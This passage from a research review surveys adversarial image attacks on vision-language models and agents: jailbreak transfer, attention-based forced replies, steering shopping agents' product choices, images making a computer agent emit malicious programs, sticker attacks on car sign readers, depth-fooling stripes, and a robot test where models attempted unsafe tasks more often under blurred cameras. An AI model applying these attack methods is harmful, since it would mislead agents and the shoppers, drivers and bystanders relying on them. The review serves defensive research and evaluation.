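Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, tried to explain why adversarial pictures transfer between classifiers but image jailbreaks don't transfer between VLMs. They argue that attacks on a model's input can transfer, while attacks on its internal representations can transfer only if the two models arrange those representations in nearly the same way.

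They prove this for a simple case. Let a network compute

f(x) = w · φ(x),

where φ(x) is the list of H numbers that represents picture x inside the network, and w is the list of weights that turns it into an output. Now build a second network that rotates every internal list and rotates its weights to match. The two networks give the same output for every possible picture, so any change to the pixels affects both equally.

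Suppose instead that the attacker adds a change δ directly to the internal list. The first network's output shifts by w · δ. The second network's output shifts by w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation. If the rotation is random, the second shift has the wrong sign half the time, and the average size of the best attack shrinks to about

√(2 / (πH))

of its original effect. For H = 4,096, that is 1.2%. Two networks can therefore agree about every picture and still not share a weakness to internal changes.

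Real networks never agree on every picture, so Gupta and colleagues also ran experiments with ten copies of a small image classifier, each trained from a different random starting point. Perturbations of the pixels worked about as well on new copies as on the ones they were made for. Perturbations of the internal layers worked just as well on the copies they were made for but mostly failed on others. There were some exceptions at the first layer, where the copies had the least chance to diverge.

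They argue that an image jailbreak counts as an internal attack, even though it starts as a change to pixels, because the real input of the language model inside a VLM is text. A picture reaches the language model as a set of vectors placed among the words, which is much like changing the model's internal state directly. They report that image jailbreaks do transfer between VLMs when these vectors are arranged similarly enough in both.

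This accounts well for the failures that Schaeffer and colleagues found. A jailbreak picture has to produce vectors that make a particular language model comply, and the component that connects the encoder to the language model determines those vectors. Two VLMs with the same encoder and language model can still have connectors that learned to arrange the vectors differently. Jailbreak pictures didn't transfer even between two VLMs that differed only in whether the connector had first been trained separately.

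The altered death cap fooled Grok even though it also reaches Grok's language model only as vectors (assuming Grok works like the open models), so the explanation, taken literally, predicts too many failures. To make Grok perceive an oyster mushroom, the attacker doesn't need to know how Grok represents one. The picture only has to push Grok's encoder towards the vectors it normally produces for oyster mushrooms, which the rest of the model has learned to interpret. Encoders trained on similar pictures and captions recognise similar things as oyster mushrooms, even if they represent them with different vectors. Language models have no such shared response to the meaningless vectors that make one of them drop its rules, because nobody trained them to have one.

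Zhang and colleagues give a similar reason for expecting mistaken perception to transfer more consistently than jailbreaks. That reason also fits the older finding that classifiers with nearly unrelated gradients still have well-aligned decision boundaries, and the *VisInject* result that topics tended to survive better than wording.

A rival explanation is the huge number of forms a picture can take, though this can't be the whole explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a picture of 512 by 512 pixels can take about 10 to the power of 1.9 million forms. With so many available, one picture may work on eight models in eight unrelated ways, without relying on anything the models have in common. Their tests support this, since breaking eight models took about as many steps as breaking one. But a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with a budget of 16/255 still has up to about 10 to the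 power of 228,000 permitted forms, and perturbations computed within that limit on just three surrogates transferred to GPT-4o. The aim of the attack seems to matter more than the number of forms available.

None of this predicts how often attacks succeed. Nor does it explain why the same pictures misled GPT-4o three to five times as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or why Claude Sonnet 5.5 is now the easier target. Testing the explanation on commercial models would require measuring how similar their internal arrangements are to those of the surrogates, which only the companies can do.

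### One picture and many questions

Different people ask models different questions about the same picture on a social media site. An attack that works for one question may fail for another, even on the same model.

In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with full access to their weights. They altered pictures to make a model give a fixed reply, such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with it", then checked whether the reply persisted when the question changed. The table compares standard projected gradient descent with a new method they designed to make the reply persist.

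| Model | Method | Same question | Similar question | Question unrelated to the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Standard | 69.2% | 52.0% | 23.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | New | 98.0% | 86.0% | 67.4% |
| InternVL-2.5 | Standard | 92.8% | 34.1% | 3.5% |
| InternVL-2.5 | New | 97.8% | 97.1% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Standard | 26.8% | 12.2% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | New | 88.0% | 79.0% | 66.2% |

An attack that works well with the original question can fail with others. *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* describes a method that forces a model to output an exact sentence. On InternVL-2.5, it worked 94.4% of the time with the original question and 0.1% of the time with unrelated ones.

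Wang and colleagues based the new method on an observation about attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. When an altered picture kept working with a new question, some parts of the language model gave much more attention to the picture than to the words. This pattern broke down when the picture failed. They therefore added a penalty to the attack that grows whenever the average attention to the picture falls below a set multiple of the average attention to the text. This makes the reply depend less on what the user asked. The large gains suggest that attention is part of why the attack works with new questions, although the new method also shrinks its steps over time, which may explain some of the improvement.

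Such an attack has limited practical use for now. Someone could post a picture that an assistant refuses to discuss or answers with a fixed sentence, but only if they have the assistant's weights. Images that force such replies are also likely to transfer badly between models.

Attacks that change what a model perceives should work on a wider range of questions, because the model bases every answer on what it perceives. In the strict test on Qwen3-VL, which asked three questions about each picture, matching embeddings succeeded far more often than optimising for output words. Even so, the model can answer some questions without relying on the false perception, as it did when asked about the headline in the altered news screenshot.

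### A test that could settle the matter

The published success rates come from researchers who could adjust their attacks after seeing the results. For example, Li and colleagues used a different step size for Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it worked better on that model. Such tuning is normal when developing a method, and real attackers would do it too, but it means outsiders can't tell from these rates how often a picture works on a model that wasn't used to design it.

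A preregistered test would fix that. The researchers would draw pairs of source and target pictures at random from a published list, compute one altered picture for each pair, and deposit the files along with the questions and the scoring rule. They would send the pictures to current commercial models only after the deposit, ideally including some models released after that date. Each model would get every picture once, so the main result would be the success rate for single attempts. A separate arm could allow ten attempts per pair, which is closer to what a patient attacker would do.

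Scoring should use the strict test for complete replacement, and people should check a sample of the scores. Every altered picture would also need an unaltered copy and a copy with unrelated noise as controls, both of which were missing from the test on historical photographs. The questions should include some that people really ask, such as whether a mushroom is safe to eat.

The test would cost little. A measured success rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 100 pairs and about 3 with 1,000. A rate of 20% or more at 8/255 would be strong evidence against the view that transfer is a laboratory effect. A rate near 1% would mean that the attacks in the case studies depend on careful choice of pictures, which would rule out most mass uses but not a single well-prepared post. Running the same files on each new model at release would show whether companies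 are making progress against old attacks, though not against new ones.

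## Whether a changed perception changes what AI agents do

In most transfer tests, a model describes a single picture. An agent that shops or operates a computer receives a whole screenshot, in which the altered picture is one item among many, and often a text list of the page's contents. It compares the options with the user's request, writes an action such as a click, and then receives a new screenshot. Any of these steps can keep a perception error from affecting the outcome. The printed product name may contradict the picture, the agent may choose by price anyway, or the user may refuse to approve the order.

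### One altered image on a web page

In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Agents*, Wu, Koh and colleagues (2024) tested agents on 200 tasks in VisualWebArena, a test environment with a working classifieds site, forum and shop. A user might ask for the planter with the most plants. The attacker has only the rights of an ordinary seller and can change each pixel value in one picture by at most 16/256. The attack succeeds only if the agent does what the attacker wants, such as choosing the attacker's planter. The team picked tasks that the best agent could already do and started each agent on the page with the altered picture, so the attack success rates apply to a capable agent that is certain to receive the image.

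Many agents of the time used a second model, a captioner, to describe each picture on the page. The captioner here was an open LLaVA model, so the attacker could compute pixel changes that made it output a chosen false sentence, which the main model then received along with the screenshot. A separate attack targeted the main model's own vision. It altered the picture so that four CLIP models embedded it closer to a false description and further from the true one, and relied on the error transferring to the main model.

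| Main model | Captioner attack | CLIP attack, no captions | CLIP attack, main model writes the captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 75% | 21% | 43% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 12% | 32% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 58% | 18% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 18% | 34% |

In the captioner attack, the main model acted on a false caption even though its own screenshot contained the evidence against it. Its vision wasn't what failed, since GPT-4V described 95% of the altered pictures accurately when the team showed them to it directly, and it never produced the attacker's sentence. Letting the main models write the captions cut the attack's success rate to 5% or 6%.

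The CLIP attack misleads the main model's vision, but it changes the agent's actions less often. GPT-4V described 58% of the manipulated pictures as the attacker intended. The agent reached the attacker's goal 43% of the time when it had such captions to work from, and 21% of the time with the screenshot alone. A simulation suggests that the picture's small size and nearby text about the original product both weaken the attack. It succeeded 13% of the time with a small picture in a large screenshot and that text nearby, 29% without the text, and 55% with a much larger picture and no text. Phone apps, which tend to have bigger pictures and fewer words, may be easier to attack than desktop shops.

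The final version of the study, *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024), measured how often false image captions changed what a GPT-4o agent did. The captioner attack put the attacker's message into 92% of the captions, but the agent carried out the attacker's goal in only 31% of the tasks. When GPT-4o wrote the captions itself, the CLIP attack corrupted 38% of them and succeeded in 19% of the tasks. So between a third and a half of the false captions led to the attacker's action. Without captions, the CLIP attack succeeded in 10% of the tasks.

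Some agents have an evaluator, a model call that reviews the finished work and can order a second attempt. The evaluator reduced the captioner attack's success rate from 31% to 25% when it had correct captions, but raised it to 36% when it had the same false captions as the agent, because it approved more of the attacker's actions and rejected some correct ones. The pattern was the same for an agent that scored several possible actions before choosing one. The attack succeeded 26% of the time when the scoring step had correct captions and 38% when it didn't.

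### Steering which product an agent picks

Developers now train models directly on screenshots, so many agents have no separate captioner to attack. In later studies, researchers mostly altered a product's own picture and counted how often the agent selected that product.

Kang, Yeon and Singh (2025), in *TRAP*, reported 100% success on three open models, LLaVA-1.5-34B, Gemma 3 and Mistral Small 3.1. The task was simpler than shopping, because the model only had to choose one of four pictures shown side by side, without using a website or taking any actions. To make one of the four, the team first generated an unappealing image from a negative description. TRAP then moved the image's CLIP embedding towards phrases such as "premium quality", and an image generator redrew it, producing a new picture rather than faintly altering the old one.

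An attack counted as successful if the model chose the new picture in more than 25 of 100 shuffled trials, the number expected by chance. A picture that the model chose 26 times therefore counted the same as one it chose every time. Kang and colleagues report that the success rate stayed high under stricter thresholds. The starting images had success rates of 14% to 21%, and the best older attack reached 36%.

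*Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) reported very different results from a harder test, in which agents started from an empty browser page, went to a mock shop and chose among five similar products. The attacker could change one product photo by 8/255, without knowing its position or the competing products. With unaltered photos, agents built on four open models chose the target 20.7% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. The rate was slightly lower with TRAP's pictures, at 17.6%, perhaps because many of them looked unnatural. The CLIP attack from the 2024 study reached 19.7%, no better than unaltered photos. Seip and Hein's own method, PRAC, reached 83.7%.

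PRAC doesn't try to make the agent perceive a different product. It works on the model's attention instead, and raises the average of

log(attention on the target photo / attention on the whole screenshot).

If the photo's share of attention rises from 10% to 60%, for example, the competing products have much less influence on the choice. Nobody measured whether the agents also misdescribed the product, but an agent can apparently choose what the attacker wants without a false belief about what is in the picture.

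The method needs the weights of the model or of a closely related one. The pictures worked almost as well on three fine-tuned versions of the attacked models, and in 35% to 58% of cases on a fourth. On GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the selection rate stayed within a few points of the baseline. Results also varied with the site. On a mock accommodation site with eight listings, each with a price and rating, the average selection rate was 50.5%, compared with 11.2% for unaltered photos. The rate was 89.4% for Qwen3-VL and 25.5% for GLM-4.6V.

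A shop may also weaken the attack without meaning to, since many sites shrink and compress uploads. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* that JPEG compression cut PRAC's success on Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%, and that an attacker who planned for the compression raised it to 53.3%. In their own tests, pictures designed to survive such processing redirected the agent on 37 of 60 shop pages before processing and 31 after. Those pictures used a budget of 64/255, about a quarter of the pixel-value range, though people could still recognise the products.

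Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2025) measured both perception and choice in *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences*. Their altered pictures, computed on 19 CLIP-style encoders, changed what GPT-4o perceived in 65.8% of cases and what Qwen2.5-VL perceived in 70%. In a separate test, they altered one thumbnail among eight products to match a popular search term, such as "marble table". GPT-4.1 then selected that product 18.8% of the time, up from 11.8%, and Qwen2.5-VL selected it 25.3% of the time, up from 6.5%. The two tests used different pictures and different OpenAI models, so their results can't be compared exactly, but the gap suggests that most misperceptions don't change which product the model selects. Rewording the product's written description had far more influence. It made GPT-4.1 select the product 67% of the time in the shopping tasks, and adding the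 pixel changes raised this only to 71%.

Visible text doesn't always protect the user, though. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) asked agents to buy the cheaper of two products with the prices on screen, and altered the picture of the expensive one. Two older open agents chose the expensive product in 82% and 79% of cases, up from 4%. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 41%, 39% and 35%, up from 2%. In the successful attacks that the team inspected, 45% of the agents' explanations acknowledged the high price but still presented the product as good value. The team optimised the pictures for a click at a known place on a known page, which is an unusual advantage for an attacker. The commercial models also had to decide from a single screenshot.

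### Making an agent run commands

The attacker may want something unrelated to the user's task. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) altered a region covering about a seventh of the screen, either in the desktop background or in a social media post. They aimed to make an agent output one of two complete malicious programs as soon as the region appeared in a screenshot. One program exhausts the computer's memory, and the other opens a pornographic website. The agents ran on Llama 3.2 Vision in Windows Agent Arena, a test environment for agents that operate Windows computers.

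A region computed for one request and one screen worked every time in that situation and never on a different screen. When the team optimised a region over 12 requests and 12 screens, it worked 75% to 100% of the time on new ones. The success rate was lower, at 38% to 67%, when the agent reached the altered post on an unfamiliar screen after several steps of browsing. An attempt counted as a success only if the output matched the planned program exactly. If such a program runs immediately, the user has no chance to compare the output with the request first.

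The attack failed on a Llama model that the team had left out of the optimisation, even though it was closely related to the others. This fits the earlier finding that images optimised for particular output rarely transfer between VLMs. *MissClick* (2026) describes a more modest attack on models that locate buttons, in which the altered image moves the click to a place the attacker chose.

### Why one shopping agent failed and another barely did

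*Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models* (Paredes La Torre, March 2026) found a large difference between two open models doing the same job. Paredes La Torre built a small online shop and an agent that received commands such as "buy a sweater", took screenshots and clicked until it bought something. The study compared three attacks at 16/255, with 630 trials for each condition. Two were white-box versions of projected gradient descent, one starting from the original picture (BIM) and the other from a random point near it (PGD). The third used four CLIP models.

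| Attack | LLaVA-1.5, correct purchases | LLaVA-1.5, reported attack success | Qwen2.5-VL, correct purchases | Qwen2.5-VL, reported attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | – | 98.3% | – |
| BIM | 47.4% | 52.6% | 93.5% | 6.5% |
| PGD | 46.2% | 53.8% | 92.3% | 7.7% |
| CLIP | 33.1% | 66.9% | 84.5% | 15.5% |

The two figures for each attack add up to 100%, so the success rates include mistakes that the agent would have made anyway. LLaVA's rate of correct purchases fell by 43, 44 and 57 percentage points compared with the unaltered shop, and Qwen's fell by 5, 6 and 14. Paredes La Torre defines success as buying the attacker's product, but the numbers fit that definition only if the agents never failed in another way, such as running out of steps. The CLIP attack makes this doubtful, because it pushed the picture's embedding away from the original without moving it toward a specific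 target.

Part of the gap in the CLIP attack probably comes from the choice of surrogates. One of the four CLIP models is the encoder that LLaVA-1.5 uses, so the attack was close to white-box for LLaVA, whereas Qwen2.5-VL has its own encoder. The choice of surrogates can't explain the results of BIM and PGD, which had full access to both models.

Input resolution may matter too. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks its input to 336 by 336 pixels, which makes product names on a shop page hard to read. Qwen2.5-VL works at close to the original size, so the names stay legible and can be checked against the pictures. The study didn't test this explanation, but an easy test would be to remove the names from the page or give both models the same small screenshot.

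The attacks may also have been too weak for Qwen. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar's region-by-region matching misled Qwen2.5-VL far more often with half this budget. Their test used single photographs rather than shop pages, but the result makes it hard to treat 6.5% as evidence that the model is robust.

### Images that mislead the model inside but not in its answer

Another possible explanation for Qwen's resistance is that its language model corrects the encoder's errors. Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupted but Correct*, looked for this in the same 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. They altered 200 ordinary photographs at 16/255 to make the model answer "A coconut." The attack targeted the encoder first and then the whole model. When the model described the photographs freely, it mentioned a coconut for only 38 of them.

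They used the logit lens to see what happened in between. It takes the numbers inside the model at a given layer, applies the final step that turns them into word scores, and shows how highly a word would rank if the model stopped there. For each altered photograph, they compared the rank of "coconut" among the 152,064 possible tokens with its rank for the original.

| Result of the attack | Photographs | Rank of "coconut" on entering the language model | Rank at the last layer |
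|---|---|---|---|
| Answer mentions a coconut | 38 | 5,724 places higher | 3,754 places higher |
| Encoder attack succeeds, answer doesn't mention it | 9 | 2,274 places higher | 3,232 places higher |
| Encoder attack falls short of its threshold | 153 (50 measured here) | 3,619 places higher | 1,580 places lower |

For the resistant photographs, "coconut" ended up ranked lower than it did for the originals, and the reversal began around layers 15 to 18 of 28. If the language model had merely ignored the false signal, "coconut" should have ended up at about the same rank as for the originals. Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the model actively suppresses the signal.

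The measurements are weak evidence for suppression over neglect. The word's average rank in the resistant group fell from about 18,200 to 19,800, and a word at either rank has almost no chance of appearing next. The researchers couldn't switch off the layers in question to see whether the coconut would then appear in the answer. The false signal was also over a third smaller in the resistant photographs when it entered the language model, so some of the difference may arise in the encoder.

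One result looks like a measurement error. Once the answer had begun with "A", the word "coconut" ranked 3,488th for all 200 photographs, altered or not, although a picture of food and a picture of a train should give different ranks. Arokiaraj and colleagues treat this rank as a fixed property of the model, but it would also stay the same if the pictures had no effect on that test. The layer measurements don't depend on this result, but it is a good reason to repeat the experiment.

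Even with these doubts, the study is a useful warning against assuming that a disturbed embedding leads to a wrong answer. The protection can't be very general, because region-by-region matching often replaced the whole content on the same family of models. Perhaps the language model can answer correctly despite a faint coconut in a photograph that otherwise clearly shows a bird, but can't when every region matches the false content, because it has no evidence of the true content. Arokiaraj and colleagues suspect that cluttered scenes, such as busy web pages, are less protected, but they haven't tested this.

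### From misperception rate to harm rate

Suppose a user asks an agent for waterproof hiking boots under $100. A seller has altered the photograph of an ordinary $90 pair so that models perceive a waterproof one, and the written description doesn't mention water. Let m be the share of agents that misperceive the boots, c the share of those misperceptions that change which pair the agent selects, and k the share of changed selections that the user catches when the agent asks for confirmation. The share of shoppers who end up with the wrong boots is then

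m × c × (1 − k).

Suppose that m is 60%, a little below what Jiang and colleagues measured on single pictures, that c is 25% and that k is 40%. Out of 1,000 agents that load the page, 600 misperceive the boots. Of these, 450 make the choice they would have made anyway, because of price, ratings or a preference for another pair. The other 150 select the seller's boots. Of their users, 60 notice and refuse and 90 buy the boots, so the harm rate is 9%.

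The result depends heavily on the two assumptions that researchers know least about. If 10% of misperceptions change the choice and users catch 80% of the wrong orders, 12 shoppers in 1,000 buy the boots. If half of misperceptions change the choice and users catch 10% of the wrong orders, 270 do. For c, the share of misperceptions that change the choice, the 2024 results on GPT-4o suggest a third to a half. The figures from Jiang and colleagues imply a share closer to 10% to 30%, but that estimate relies on a rough comparison between their two tests.

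The value of k is a guess. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Operator asked for confirmation before placing an order, but also that people supervising such agents often missed actions because the screen changed so fast. In interviews with 12 people for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), lapses in supervision often happened without the person noticing. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies on checking an agent's work, which found that the agent's built-in assumptions and people's shifting criteria made errors harder to find. None of these studies used adversarial images.

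Users surely catch some kinds of error more often than others. They would easily notice the candy watch that Zhang and colleagues got a shopping browser to recommend. The boots are harder to catch, because the order page shows a normal photograph and a price within the budget. If the agent also describes the boots as waterproof, the confirmation step may even reassure the user.

A low rate can still be worthwhile for the seller, who needs only one altered picture and may show it to thousands of agents. The formula leaves out attacks such as PRAC, which can change the choice without causing a misperception. It also doesn't apply to the death cap example, where the assistant's answer goes to a person who may act on it.

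### What nobody has measured on current agents

No published study seems to have followed the same altered pictures through a current commercial agent, from how the model describes them to what the agent selects and what the user approves. Zhao and colleagues changed how current commercial models described pictures, but didn't test agents. Seip and Hein tested agents, but the two commercial models they tried were small, cheap ones. They also computed their pictures to attract attention in open models, not to change what a product looks like.

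A useful test would run each shopping task three times: with the original picture, the altered one, and the original plus random noise as strong as the alteration. It would count purchases of the attacker's product separately from other wrong purchases and failures to finish. The agents should start from the user's request rather than the page with the altered picture, because an agent that opens the product page may find other photographs and reviews that correct the error. The test shop should process uploaded pictures the way real shops do.

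Researchers need to test the confirmation step with people. Participants would give an agent a shopping task, some agents would pick the wrong product because of an altered picture, and the researchers would count how many participants approved the order. The experiment should include both subtle errors, like the boots, and obvious ones. It should also compare a bare request for approval with one that lists the features the agent relied on and where it found them.

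## Whether the attacks work through a camera in the physical world

A shopping agent usually receives an altered picture as a file, with most of the attacker's pixel values intact. Cars and robots take their own pictures, so an attacker has to change something in front of the lens, and the change must still work after the camera captures it. The threat to cars and robots therefore depends mostly on whether attacks work through a camera. The death cap photograph was uploaded to Grok, and most pictures in posts and shop listings also reach assistants as files, so people who rely on assistants would still be at risk even if every physical attack failed.

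Most studies measure only whether a component errs, such as when a detector misses a stop sign. That error becomes a failure of the whole system only if the car then doesn't slow down, and it harms someone only if the driver also doesn't step in and there is somebody to hit.

### What a printed pattern has to survive

Distance alone destroys much of a fine pattern. For a camera with a focal length of f pixels, an object of width W at distance Z appears

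f × W / Z

pixels wide. If f is 1,600, a stop sign 75 cm wide spans 120 pixels at 10 metres and 24 at 50 metres. Stripes that are each one pixel wide at 10 metres share a pixel with four others at 50 metres, where they blend into a flat average. A pattern that works from both distances has to be coarse, which also makes it easier for people to notice.

A printer can't reproduce every colour on a screen, and a passing cloud can shift a sign's pixel values by far more than 8 steps out of 255. Viewing a printed pattern at an angle compresses it, and movement blurs it. The faint perturbations of the earlier experiments are unlikely to work under these conditions, so physical attacks mostly use bold patterns on stickers, posters or clothing.

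Cars and robots also take many pictures of the same object. At 30 frames a second, a car takes 120 pictures of a sign during a four-second approach, and its software may combine the detector's results from those pictures before the car acts. A pattern that misleads the detector in only one frame might not change what the car does.

### The dispute over stop signs

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) reported the best-known early test in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. They printed altered photographs, photographed the prints with a phone, and ran the results through an image classifier. When the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack, changed each pixel value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, the classifier misread about two thirds of the prints. It also misread about a fifth of the unaltered prints, so the attack accounts for only part of the errors. Attacks that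 took many small steps lost more of their effect when printed and photographed than the single-step attack did, apparently because their changes were more delicate.

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterned spectacle frames to mislead face-recognition networks whose weights they could access. They computed each pattern to work across several photographs of the wearer, and favoured smooth patterns in colours their printer could reproduce. One wearer passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of the photographs, while another impersonation worked in only about 16%. They took the photographs indoors, in steady light.

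In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues objected that physical tests had ignored how distance and angle change as a camera moves. They printed stop signs altered with standard methods and filmed them from a moving car, and an object detector recognised the signs in most frames. They suspected that each perturbation worked only over a small range of distances. They wrote that adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact" if nobody could make a perturbation that worked from most viewpoints.

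Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues answered within weeks in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). Their method, expectation over transformation, doesn't optimise the picture as it is. It optimises the average result over many random ways of viewing it, and looks for the x′ that makes

average over t of log P(y | t(x′))

as large as possible. Here y is the target label, and each t is a random combination of changes such as rotation, enlargement, darker light and camera noise. In each round, the software draws a fresh batch of these transformations, applies them to the current picture, calculates a gradient through each one and takes a step along the average. They also applied the limit on visible change to the transformed pictures, since those are what a viewer would compare.

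The logarithm sharply lowers the score of a pattern that fails from some viewpoints. A pattern that gives the target label a probability of 99% at one distance and 1% at four others has an average score of about −3.7. One that gives 60% at all five distances scores about −0.5, so the optimiser favours it. The random crops that improve transfer between models work on the same principle.

Athalye and colleagues used the method to design the surface of a 3D-printed turtle. A classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from various viewpoints. For a baseball meant to be labelled an espresso, the figure was 59. Making an attack work across a wider range of conditions generally requires larger changes, which make the pattern more visible.

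Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) applied a similar method to a real stop sign in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*. They combined photographs of the sign from different positions with simulated changes, and confined the pattern to a few black and white stickers that could pass for vandalism. Their classifier classified the sign as a speed limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the frames they sampled from video taken in a moving car.

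Lu and colleagues then ran published pictures and video of these signs through two standard detectors, which still found the stop signs. Eykholt's classifier only had to name the sign in a cropped picture, whereas a detector has to find the sign in a whole street scene, at whatever size it appears.

The two teams' measurements are compatible, and the teams disagreed about less than their papers' titles suggest. Lu and colleagues had asked whether one pattern could work from most viewpoints, and the turtle and the stickers showed that it could. Lu and colleagues were right that fooling a classifier on cropped signs is little evidence that a detector can be fooled. But three of the four researchers behind *NO Need to Worry* built patterns that fooled detectors before the end of 2017, and in 2018 the sticker team hid a stop sign from one detector in 63.5% of outdoor video frames. Nobody in this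 exchange measured what a car would do.

### Tests on production cars

In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign reader. The researchers altered speed limit signs without access to the car's software, using random transformations to make the patterns work on the road. The signs consistently misled the system in real driving, but we can't infer from one commercial system how many others would fail.

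Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Of the cars, anonymised as C1 to C4, C1 reads stop signs, C3 and C4 read speed limits, and C2 reads both. They chose the three published attacks that had worked on unfamiliar models in physical tests, all of which use stickers to hide a sign from the detector. They computed each attack on two public detectors, which served as surrogates for the cars' own systems. This gave 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, sign and car, and they ran each one three times on the roof of a parking structure.

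Two of the 30 combinations worked every time and the rest never did, for an overall success rate of 6.7%. The average in the original papers was 51.6% on other academic models. Both successes were against stop signs on C2, and neither attack hid speed limit signs from that car. The attack with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, although its inventors had reported success on an unidentified commercial vehicle.

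A poor reproduction could explain such a result, because none of the three teams had released its code and Wang and colleagues had to write their own versions. To check, they tested these versions on the original surrogate models. Two came within three percentage points of the published success rates, and the third did much better than its published rate.

They then looked for features of the cars that might defeat the attacks, and found that three of the four store signs in memory. They showed a parked car a sign for as little as one second, hid the sign for up to a minute, then drove the car past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 still displayed the sign correctly. An ordinary tracking program drops an object after about three seconds, but these cars stored the sign until they had passed its position.

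This memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to plant a false one. Suppose a car has n chances to register a sign as it approaches, and the attack works with probability p at each, independently of the others. Hiding a real sign requires the attack to work every time, which happens with probability pⁿ, while planting a false sign requires it to work at least once, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For ten chances, these probabilities are as follows.

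| Success at each chance | Hides a real sign | Plants a false sign |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | almost 100% |

Successive frames look alike, so successes and failures come in runs, which makes hiding somewhat easier than in the table and planting somewhat harder. Even so, when Wang and colleagues recalculated published results to account for memory, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from between about 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the detector's weights. Lu and colleagues therefore had a point about how many views a moving car gets, at least for attackers who want to hide something, but each extra view gives an attacker with a fake sign another opportunity.

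Memory can't explain all of the failures, though. None of the attacks worked on C1, the only car without it. C2 remembers stop signs, yet it was the only car that the attacks misled. Poor transfer from the public detectors is a simpler explanation for C1 and may largely explain the failures on C3 and C4. Wang and colleagues call memory only one possible major factor.

The low test speed probably made the attack harder. For safety, the cars drove at 5 mph, taking about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres. At 30 mph they would take less than four, leaving fewer chances to register the sign. But the tests took place on sunny afternoons, and rain or dusk might have either ruined the stickers' effect or made the signs harder to read even without an attack. Wang and colleagues also didn't try to make these cars detect signs that weren't there, which their analysis suggests would be easier.

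The study tested whether the car displayed the sign to the driver when it should have. This measures errors by the whole sign-reading system, which is a stricter standard than the share of frames in which an attack works. But the driver can still see a stop sign with stickers on it, and the study doesn't show that any car would have driven through a junction. Sceptics had also pointed out that an attacker who wanted that to happen could knock the sign down.

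### Stripes that mislead depth estimation

A car also needs to know how far away things are, and some cars and robots work this out with two cameras side by side. Software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them. If the cameras are a distance B apart and the shift is d pixels, the point's distance is

Z = f × B / d.

With a focal length f of 1,000 pixels and the cameras 12 cm apart, the back of a car 20 metres ahead shifts by 6 pixels between the two pictures. If the car has vertical stripes that repeat every 6 pixels in the picture, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour, get a shift of 12 pixels, and put the car at 10 metres.

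The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that such patterns can make many systems misjudge distance. Researchers led by Sara Rampazzi, with colleagues at two Japanese universities, tested several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and found this weakness in all of them. In one test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a real vehicle. The perception system placed part of the vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Even a small pattern can cause an error if it is in the right place, and other patterns can make an obstacle seem farther away.

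Unlike the stickers on stop signs, these patterns don't require the attacker to have a surrogate model whose errors match the target's, because the ambiguity is in the scene itself. The problem can also arise without an attacker, since a fence can have stripes too. Rampazzi describes it as a safety problem that doesn't require anyone to imagine a sophisticated attacker.

The University of Florida gives no error rates and doesn't report how often a car braked. Its account shows a large error in the component that could plausibly cause the whole vehicle to make an error. Sudden braking could then cause a rear-end collision, but this is a prediction.

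### Robots with blurred or falsified pictures

In autumn 2026, Robocurve, a company that tests AI models on real robots, examined what such models do when their camera images are poor or false. Its test, RoboSpoof, gave five recent models control of a robot with two arms and three cameras. The models were OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The technology journalist Antipov (2026) writes in *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* that each model received five tasks it should refuse, including stabbing an object that was really a baby doll, pouring water into a toaster, and making someone a drink from a bottle labelled as bleach. The bottles were empty and the electrical parts had no power.

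| What the cameras delivered | Trials with an unsafe attempt |
|---|---|
| Clear pictures | 81 of 300 (27%) |
| Blurred pictures | 263 of 300 (88%) |
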